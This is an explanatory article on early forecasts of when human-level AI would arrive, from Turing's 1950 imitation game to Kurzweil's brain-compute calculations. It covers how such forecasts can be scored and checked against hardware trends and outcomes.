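# Early estimates of when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive, and how they turned out

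## What these forecasts predict and how they can be checked

Human-level artificial intelligence (human-level AI) is a machine that can do the intellectual work an adult human can do. Since 1950, computer scientists, roboticists and futurists have published dates for its arrival, and many of those dates have passed. Checking these forecasts takes care because the forecasters meant different things by machines matching people and worded their dates in ways that require different tests.

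The definition leaves open how many kinds of work the machine must do, how well, and at what price. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a testable version. The machine must handle 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, perform each at least as well as a paid worker of median skill in that job, need no more than six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker. Changing any of these numbers can change the arrival date. Muehlhauser also noted that forecasters rarely define their target so precisely. A fair check uses the forecaster's own definition, or the general one if the forecaster gave none.

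### Hardware, ability and price

Early forecasters often conflated three claims. The first is that a computer will reach hardware parity, meaning that it matches an estimate of the brain's processing speed or memory, whatever software it runs. The second is that some program will show human-level ability, and the third is that machines with this ability will be cheap and common. Given an estimate for the brain, an engineer can check hardware parity from a computer's specifications. Checking ability requires tests of what the machine does, and checking price and spread requires market data.

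The assumed price of a computer can by itself move a forecast date by decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected supercomputers to have more than enough power to mimic a human mind within about ten years, but he expected suitable machines costing about $1,000 only in the 2020s. He reasoned that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do what an ordinary person can do. Going from $20 million to $1,000 requires the price of computing to halve a little over 14 times, which takes about 14 years if it halves every year and 29 if it halves every two years. Both of Moravec's dates are for sufficient hardware, not for a working program.

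A capability can also exist long before it is widely used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, when it is used in widely available products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (a concept close to human-level AI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The delay varies. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

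### Measuring brains and computers

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Early forecasters often counted synapses as the brain's "wiring". When a neuron fires, a voltage spike travels down its output fibre to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that alter the next cell's voltage. The strength of that effect changes with the two cells' past activity, which is why forecasters have treated synapses as the brain's memory.

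The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, according to Carlsmith (2020) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Writers often say the human brain has 100 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed the available counts and concluded that the number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average of about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and a total of 150 trillion.

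Many early forecasters measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The original Macintosh of 1984 ran at half a MIPS, or 500,000 instructions a second, by Moravec's figures. The usual measure today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts only arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs roughly 10<sup>14</sup> (100 trillion) FLOP/s. The two units have no fixed conversion rate, so converting an old MIPS forecast into FLOP/s adds some uncertainty.

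A brain-compute estimate states how many operations per second a computer needs to do what the brain does. Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS. Carlsmith found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible, a 10,000-fold range.

### Doubling time and Moore's law

Forecasters who base their dates on hardware parity need to know how fast computers improve. They usually express this as a doubling time, the time a quantity such as computing power per dollar takes to double. Moravec (1998) reports in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that personal computers went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to a little over 100 in 1997. Tenfold growth in four years is about 3.3 doublings, or one about every 1.2 years.

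The date then follows from one line of arithmetic:

years to parity = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(brain-compute estimate ÷ present speed)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A computer that falls short by a factor of 1,000 needs about ten, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Ten doublings take ten years if speed doubles annually, 15 if it doubles every 18 months and 20 if it doubles every two years. A tenfold error in the brain-compute estimate changes the count by only 3.3 doublings, so the method can work with fairly crude neuroscience. But larger errors still matter, and Carlsmith's range spans 13.3 doublings, or about 27 years at a two-year doubling time. An error in the doubling time is worse in one respect, because it lengthens or shortens the whole forecast horizon, the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it names.

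The best-known doubling is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, studied how many components a chip should hold to minimise the cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reported that this number had roughly doubled each year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the law's origin, he noted in 1975 that the industry had met his projection, and he lowered the future rate to one doubling every two years. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean the two-year version.

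Moore's law is an observed regularity in the number of components on a chip. Chip makers adopted it as a target, which helped keep it true. Processing speed and computing power per dollar have their own doubling times, so a forecaster who applies Moore's law to them makes a further assumption. The 1965 projection is still a good model of a checkable forecast, because it gives a quantity, a number and a year. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to check because human-level ability has nothing as easy to count as components.

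### Scoring each form of forecast

Suppose someone said in 1994 that human-level AI was 21 years away, which would put its arrival in 2015. Whether the forecast turns out right depends on how the rest of it is worded.

"In 21 years" names a single year. Almost any such forecast will miss its exact year, so it is more useful to score how far off it was and in which direction. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict events, scores dates by their distance in days from the true date. If the event has not happened yet, the scorer can give only a minimum for the miss. If 2024 ended without human-level AI, the date of 2015 would be at least ten years too early, and that minimum would grow by a year with each further year without it.

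Scoring a forecast of "about 21 years" requires a tolerance, which the speaker did not give. A workable convention is to allow a quarter of the horizon on either side, which here is about five years each way, from 2010 to 2020. The scorer has to fix the tolerance before looking at the outcome, because otherwise they could widen it to count any miss as correct.

A forecast that human-level AI will arrive "within 21 years" sets 2015 as the deadline. It is correct if the AI arrives in 1996 or in 2015, and wrong only if 2015 ends without it. A forecast of "at least 21 years" makes 2015 the earliest date, so it is wrong only if the AI arrives before then.

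A range such as "15 to 30 years", here 2009 to 2024, is right if human-level AI arrives within it. Wider ranges are more likely to be right, so a fair comparison of two forecasters must account for width. Some forecasters also give a probability. In 2015 Muehlhauser gave a 70% chance of arrival in 10 to 120 years, or between 2025 and 2135. Arrival in 2200 would count against his forecast but not refute it, because he left a 30% chance for dates outside that range.

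A forecaster's median year is the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival, so "a 50% chance within 21 years" makes the median year 2015. For a group, the median year is the middle answer. If five people name 2030, 2035, 2050, 2090 and 2300, the median is 2050, but the one distant answer raises the average to 2101. Surveys often combine the two senses by reporting the middle of the respondents' 50% years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that AI researchers' answers also depended on whether the survey fixed the year and asked for a probability or fixed the probability and asked for a year.

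No single outcome can show that a 50% forecast was wrong. The standard measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with arrival counting as 1 and non-arrival as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scores become informative when averaged over many questions. Ben Goldhaber of the forecasting platform Metaculus reported in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) that its users had averaged 0.146 on questions about AI progress, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Forecasts of human-level AI do not provide many separate questions, because they all concern more or less the same event. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

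The table applies these rules to three imaginary outcomes.

| Wording in 1994 | Arrival in 2005 | Arrival in 2017 | No arrival by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 21 years" | Date 10 years too late | Date 2 years too early | Date at least 10 years too early |
| "About 21 years" (2010 to 2020) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "15 to 30 years" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Within 21 years" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
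| "At least 21 years" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "A 50% chance within 21 years" | Brier score 0.25 | Brier score 0.25 | Brier score 0.25 |

A date can also depend on a condition, as in "21 years, if funding doubles". If funding doubled, the forecast counts as a plain "in 21 years"; otherwise it counts as neither right nor wrong. Such a forecast can be scored only if an outsider can check the condition. A forecast that holds only "given enough effort" cannot be shown to be wrong, because its defenders can always reply that the effort fell short.

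Published predictions seldom take the same form, so researchers have to convert them into a common one. AI Impacts, in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, reduced each public statement to one or both of two dates: a year from which human-level AI is more likely than not, and a year until which it is less likely than not. "In about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had analysed an earlier version of the collection, gave every statement a single median year. Their method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The AI Impacts method can also distort statements, because it records a remark that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as a forecast for 3000.

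### Why hardware and ability need separate verdicts

A forecaster can correctly predict when hardware will match the brain and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive, because it also requires the right software. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's neural connections since 1986, and a list of all 7,000 fits on any computer. But Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

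With machine learning, a computer fast enough to run a human-level program might still be much too slow to produce one. Engineers produce a modern AI model by training it, which means running it on a great many examples and adjusting it as they go. The total number of operations this takes, called the training compute, can be far larger than the number the finished model needs to do a task. One image-recognition model that Carlsmith cites uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. A computer that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second but take more than a day to train the model.

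A date based on parity can also be too late. Engineers do not have to copy the brain's methods, and a better algorithm can make up for slower hardware, so human-level AI could arrive before parity.

### Forecasts whose dates lie ahead

A forecast usually can't be scored before its date. But if human-level AI arrives before then, a forecast that it would come "within" that time has proved right, and a forecast that it would take "at least" that long has proved wrong. Until a forecast can be scored, an observer can check only its assumptions, such as whether computing power per dollar is still doubling at the rate the forecaster expected.

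The forecasts that can be checked so far are also skewed toward early dates. If one forecast from 1998 was for 2015 and another was for 2045, an observer in 2026 who judges that human-level AI has not arrived can mark the first as too early but has to leave the second open. A tally of settled forecasts will therefore make forecasters as a group look more optimistic than they were.

### How forecasters arrived at their dates

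Some researchers relied on their own judgement of how quickly the field was moving. Others counted the brain's neurons and connections and estimated the year computers would match them. Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Some forecasters started with a date for the hardware and added time for the software. Surveys and collections compile the dates many people have given.

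## Dates from the judgement of individual researchers, 1950 to 1995

The mathematician Alan Turing published one of the first dated forecasts in 1950, when only a few electronic computers were running. He based it on his own judgement of how fast people could solve the remaining problems, and most forecasters of the next two decades also relied on their own judgement. Some of them worked out a memory size or a cost, but they seldom used these figures to derive the date.

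### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a machine, and then says which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore have to mislead the interrogator at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if the interrogator were guessing. The computers would need about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage. Allowing a margin of a quarter of the fifty years either way, the predicted date falls between roughly 1988 and 2012.

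Turing also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Neither forecast is about human-level AI, since a program could keep up a five-minute conversation and still be unable to do most jobs. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but gave no date.

Turing thought the main problem was programming. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of it held visual impressions, so 10<sup>9</sup> ought to be enough for conversation. The Manchester computer he used held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly one six-thousandth of that, though he considered 10<sup>7</sup> practicable with existing techniques. He saw no need for faster machines, because the parts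 of existing ones already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The remaining task was to write the program. Turing produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. Working every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits in that time, close to his storage figure. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

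Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing meant the paper as propaganda, to make philosophers and scientists take machine intelligence seriously (quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper). Turing's fifty-year prediction is therefore better read as a conjecture in support of a research programme than as a careful estimate.

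### Simon's predictions for 1967

By 1957 researchers had working programs to point to. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, together with J. C. Shaw, had written one that found proofs of mathematical theorems, the Logic Theorist. On 14 November Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he and Newell had prepared together, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

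- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

None of these amounts to human-level AI. Simon did say that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but the only date he gave was "in a visible future".

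Simon based his confidence on a new kind of program. Computers had so far solved problems with a known procedure that was sure to give the answer. Most of an executive's important decisions have no such procedure, and often no numerical goal. People make these decisions using heuristics, rules of thumb that often work, and Simon believed that computers had begun to do the same. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes his examples. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. A computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint, another designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, one played a fair game of draughts (checkers), and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were still very few. He chose ten years because of the pace of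 research, and offered no calculation.

Chess mattered because many of the field's founders thought it contained the core of human intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, in a history quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), write that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few principles governed all intelligent behaviour. The researchers thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them to other work. Nobody, they add, paid attention to the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional, or to the brilliant people who played mediocre chess. Some chess players doubted the forecast from the start. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one who recalled seeing the articles about Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program and laughing at the prediction, "because I knew too much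 about chess".

In 1960 Simon put a date on the broader claim, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving him the typing. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from the work that would stay with people "economically". If we take him literally, he forecast human-level ability by 1980 but did not claim that it would be cheap enough to replace everyone.

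### Good's changing dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave fuller reasons than Simon and changed his date several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that developing "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". This gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989.

Good's range of 1972 to 1989 applies only "if it is done during the next 100 years", that is, by 2059. He considered this more likely than not. If he had put the chance of that at 60%, his chance of arrival within the range could have been no higher than 60%.

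Good listed reasons for and against an early date. The human cortex has billions of neurons, and a chimpanzee's has almost as many, which suggested that even a brain of that size might fall well short of human thought. Evolution had also operated for a very long time over a wide area. In favour of an early date, he expected electronic components to become small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast within ten years. Engineers could also select designs intelligently, avoiding the waste of blind evolution. Programs had already simulated some intelligent behaviour, and people could study their own conscious thought by introspection. He did not weigh these points numerically, so his estimate of 20 years remained a guess.

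In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that engineers would first build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but a small further increase in cost would be enough for one with the potential of the infant Newton. People would educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would then advance explosively. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He set the cost so high because the cortex has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred input fibres each.

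Programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems encouraged him. One had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. He thought some of the machines' proofs were better than those their programmers would have found. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would still be useful for retrieving information and translating languages, but he thought it more likely that there was none.

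In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good set a more demanding target, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The table compares his dates, the last two as reported by Muehlhauser.

| Forecast made | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989, around a central guess of 1979 |
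| 1962 | Machines that bring about explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, around a central guess of 1994 |

Between 1962 and 1970 Good's central date moved sixteen years later, so he put the event eight years further off in 1970 than he had in 1962. The targets of the two forecasts differ somewhat, but in 1962 he already expected the machines he was forecasting to surpass human scientists. By 1970 he was also relying more on components and neuron counts. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* summarises the basis of the 1970 forecast as sufficiently cheap, fast and well-organised electronics, or a good understanding of language, together with the number of neurons in the brain.

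### Minsky in 1967 and 1970

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the deadline falls between 1987 and 1997. Even with a fixed date, the forecast is hard to score because "few" and "substantially" leave room for exceptions. Minsky pointed to machines that played games and learned to play them, did abstract mathematics and dealt with sentences in ordinary language.

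The much shorter forecast that people often attribute to Minsky comes from Brad Darrach's article in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. According to Darrach, other researchers thought the timetable wishful and asked for 15 years.

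Minsky denied having said it. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months. According to Crevier, it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

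None of this shows what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977. A tally of Minsky's forecasts should use the 1967 statement, because it is in his own published words.

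### Why the early programs seemed to promise so much

Draughts, chess and theorem proving are hard for most people, so a machine that did them even moderately well seemed much of the way to general intelligence. Many researchers also expected psychologists to work out how people think within a few years, after which programmers could copy the method. On both assumptions, the remaining work would be similar to what had already been done, and a decade or two seemed more than enough time.

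A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", because researchers who had got a simple system working assumed they were already on the way to an intelligent one. Attempts to extend such systems usually ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every choice. A program that considers 30 options at each turn has 900 sequences to examine after two turns and 810,000 after four. A method that works on a small puzzle can therefore fail on a slightly larger one, and faster computers help only a little.

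Allen Newell was one of the optimists. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), after the first burst of work he turned to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept his own programs, the Logic Theorist and its successors, from growing into a general theory of the mind. He was still working on these problems more than thirty years later.

### Shannon and other doubters

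Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but only if someone could first describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could. He said computers had achieved only "qualified success" at simulating thought, and that pattern recognition, judgement and insight remained unusually difficult for them. He suspected that these tasks needed a different type of machine, which might be very hard to invent.

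Shannon considered hardware the smaller problem and thought the components would probably be ready if someone solved the theoretical question within a few years. In 1963 he wrote that the brain had some ten billion neurons while simulated networks had at most a few thousand, and that even with ten billion circuit elements nobody would know how to connect them. He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He gave no year, so his view can't be scored as Simon's or Good's can.

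At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was static and "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if given the right program. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

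In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a study group for the US Air Force did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider was interested in the years before then, when people and computers would work together. He estimated that this period would last 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI programs of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

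### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether AI had a history of over-hype that should make people discount current forecasts. He read histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original texts. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that some of the founders expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. He also found that later writers often exaggerate the best-known predictions. Simon and Minsky did not persuade most people. The vast majority of early AI publications give no date, and only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined come from AI scientists writing before 1971.

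That is good evidence that few people published optimistic dates, but weaker evidence about what everyone else thought. A researcher who gave no date may have been sceptical, or may have agreed with Simon and seen no reason to publish one. Muehlhauser could document only one clearly cautious AI scientist from before 1968, Shannon, and Pierce said he was no expert on computers. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists, about a quarter expected adult-level machines within 20 years, which suggests that the optimists were a minority but more than a handful.

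The collection is also incomplete. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, assembled it, and Muehlhauser came across forecasts in his reading that they had missed. He also acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight. He might well have believed the optimists at the time if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them, but he thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours.

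### Vinge and the futurologists at BT

After about 1973, few experts spoke of expecting human-level AI within the next few decades. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. Forecasts with dates became common again in the 1990s, and this time many came from futurists.

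Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's idea of the ultraintelligent machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human appears and human affairs as we know them end. He argued that this was less than thirty years away, or by 2023, and also gave a range of 2005 to 2030. We need to score these predictions separately, because an arrival in 2027 would be too late for the first prediction but within the range of the second. AI Impacts describes his argument as largely an extrapolation of hardware, so he relied less than Simon had on the progress of particular programs.

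Vinge's prediction was about AI smarter than humans. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in its database of predictions, he said that "if we ever succeed" in making machines as smart as people, smarter ones would soon follow. This statement leaves open whether human-level AI will arrive.

In January 1995 Peter Cochrane and Ian Pearson of BT, the British telecommunications company, published a list called "200 futures for 2020" in the journal *British Telecommunications Engineering*. Cerillion, a telecoms software company, reviewed the list in *Back to the Future* (2025). Cochrane and Pearson expected computers faster than 10 trillion operations a second in 2004, home information systems that understood ordinary language in 2005, and three-dimensional video conferencing in 2023. The entries that Cerillion reviewed include no date for human-level AI.

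*The ultimate PC* (Connor, 1995), a report for *The Independent* that May, quoted Cochrane as saying that by 2015 a computer would equal a person "in terms of storing the stuff you and I can store". The first such machines would be supercomputers, and desktop computers would follow five years later. Cochrane reasoned that the information carried by optical fibres was doubling every year and that memory chips were growing almost as fast. His forecast was about memory capacity, but Connor also wrote of computers that would "match human brain power", which a reader could easily have taken as a forecast of machines as intelligent as people.

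Pearson did make that forecast. In a mailing-list post, *Re: New Scientist Note*, Finney (2002) quoted the prediction on Pearson's web page that by 2015 computers would "catch up in overall intelligence with humans" and would be designing their own successors. Four years later, in an interview that Slashdot summarised in *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (2006), Pearson still expected the first computers as smart as people by 2015. His horizon had shrunk from 13 years to nine, as expected when a forecaster keeps the same date, whereas Good's had grown.

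Finney also checked some of Pearson's nearer predictions, which included AI doctors by 2001 and robot talk-show hosts by 2003. He judged that only about a third of the items for 2002 and 2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations or small projects. His count was informal, but he could make it years before 2015 because Pearson had dated his predictions.

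## Dates from counting the brain's neurons and connections

Cochrane's forecast for 2015 compared how much computers and people can store. Other forecasters also compared how fast the two work. They counted the brain's neurons and connections, estimated how often each connection carries a signal, and worked out when a computer would handle as many signals per second.

Comparisons between brains and computers are nearly as old as computers. Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient?* traces them to *The Computer and the Brain*, a book by the mathematician John von Neumann, who pioneered the design most computers still use. By the late 1970s, some enthusiasts were using the comparison to predict dates. In *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, a 1997 exchange on the Extropians mailing list for futurists, one participant remembered predicting in those years that computers would be able to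 simulate a brain in real time by about 2025. Another had done the same calculation and got the same result.

### How the calculation works

The method treats the brain as a very large version of the artificial neural networks that engineers were building in the 1980s. Every connection in such a network has a strength. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and sends out its own signal if the total passes a threshold. A computer running the network must therefore do one small calculation for every signal that crosses a connection.

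Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a reprint of an article from February 1989, describes a network called NetTalk that taught itself to pronounce English text. It had 300 units and just over 10,000 connections. If each connection carried 200 signals a second, a computer would need to do about 2 million connection calculations per second to keep up. The calculation for the brain has the same form:

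1. Estimate the number of neurons.
2. Multiply by the average number of connections per neuron.
3. Multiply by the number of signals each connection carries per second. This gives the brain-compute estimate.
4. Divide by the speed of a present machine to get the gap.
5. Work out how many doublings will close the gap, and multiply by the doubling time.

The last two steps are the earlier formula for hardware parity, doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(brain figure ÷ machine figure).

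One participant in the 1997 exchange assumed that the brain has 10<sup>13</sup> synapses, each needing 100 calculations per second and ten bytes of memory. Matching it would therefore require 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. A workstation of the time managed about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second and held about 10<sup>8</sup> bytes, a million times too little of each. Processor speeds had risen from roughly 2 megahertz in 1977 to 200 in 1997, or tenfold per decade. At that pace, workstations would be fast enough in 60 years, by 2057. If memory grew a thousandfold per decade, they would have enough of it in 20 years, by 2017.

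### Kurzweil's 1992 essay

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a full version of the calculation in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a 1992 column for *Library Journal*. He wrote that neurons are about a million times slower than electronic circuits, but that they and their connections all work at the same time. He assumed 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections in total. At 200 calculations per second for each connection, the brain would perform 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second.

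For the machine, Kurzweil chose the Ricoh RN100, a specialised computer that simulated neurons in hardware and could process 128 million connections per second. The brain figure is 156 million times this speed, which he rounded to 150 million. Closing that gap takes about 27.2 doublings.

Kurzweil stated Moore's law as a doubling of computing speeds and densities every 18 months. At that rate, closing a 150-million-fold gap would take 27.2 doublings, or about 41 years, ending in 2033. He forecast 2012 instead because he argued that engineers can double both the number of computing elements in a neural computer and the speed of each one every 18 months, so the machine handles four times as many connections per second. That is a doubling every nine months, or about a thousandfold increase every seven and a half years, which closes the gap in about 20 years instead of 41.

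A machine with twice as many elements, each working twice as fast, does four times the work. But Kurzweil had also explained Moore's law as meaning that every 18 months the same money buys a computer that is twice as fast. If that describes the whole machine, he counted part of the improvement twice in his fourfold figure. As evidence he offered Ricoh's newly announced model, which was 12 times faster than the one from two years before, while his rule predicts only a 6.3-fold gain over that period. But two models from one company, in a young line of products, are weak evidence for a trend lasting two decades.

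For memory, Kurzweil assumed that the brain stores one value at each of its 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and he expected computers to match this in about 27 years, in 2019. He did not give a starting figure. Here he seems to have used a plain 18-month doubling, which also fits his remark that the memory a given sum could buy had grown 150 million times since 1950. Twenty-seven years contain 18 such doublings, a gain of about 262,000 times, so his starting machine would have had to hold some 380 million values. The Mac Classic, an Apple computer that Moravec uses as an example, had only four megabytes. With one byte per value, it falls short of the brain by a factor of 25 million, and closing that gap from 1992 would take about 37 years, until 2029.

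Kurzweil extended the calculation to 2040, when he expected a personal computer to simulate 10,000 brains, each running 10,000 times faster than a human one. Doubling every 18 months from 2019 to 2040 gives 14 doublings, or a factor of 16,384. He evidently applied that factor to both capacity and speed, then rounded down. He expected chips to keep improving for decades because they were still flat and engineers could one day stack thousands of layers of circuits into a cube.

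Both of Kurzweil's dates are for hardware that matches the brain's. He wrote that speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, because the machine's organisation matters at least as much and it would still have to learn. He pointed out that people need a couple of decades of learning before they are ready for most useful work. He suggested scanning parts of the brain to find out how its regions are wired and building artificial networks on the same pattern, but he set no date for this.

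### How Kurzweil restated his dates

Kurzweil returned to the calculation in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to The Independent's *A creature like Stanley Kubrick's HAL has yet to see `life'*, he kept the brain figure of 20 million billion calculations per second and predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2020. That was eight years later than the date predicted in 1992, and still about 20 years away.

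A change in the type of machine could explain the whole delay. The 2012 date was for a "personal neural computer", and Kurzweil had written in 1992 that such specialised machines ran neural networks about a thousand times faster than ordinary PCs could simulate them. Making up that factor takes ten doublings, or seven and a half years at his rate of one doubling every nine months, which moves the date from 2012 to 2020. But slower progress would have almost the same effect, since closing the 1992 gap of 27.2 doublings at one doubling a year would take until 2019.

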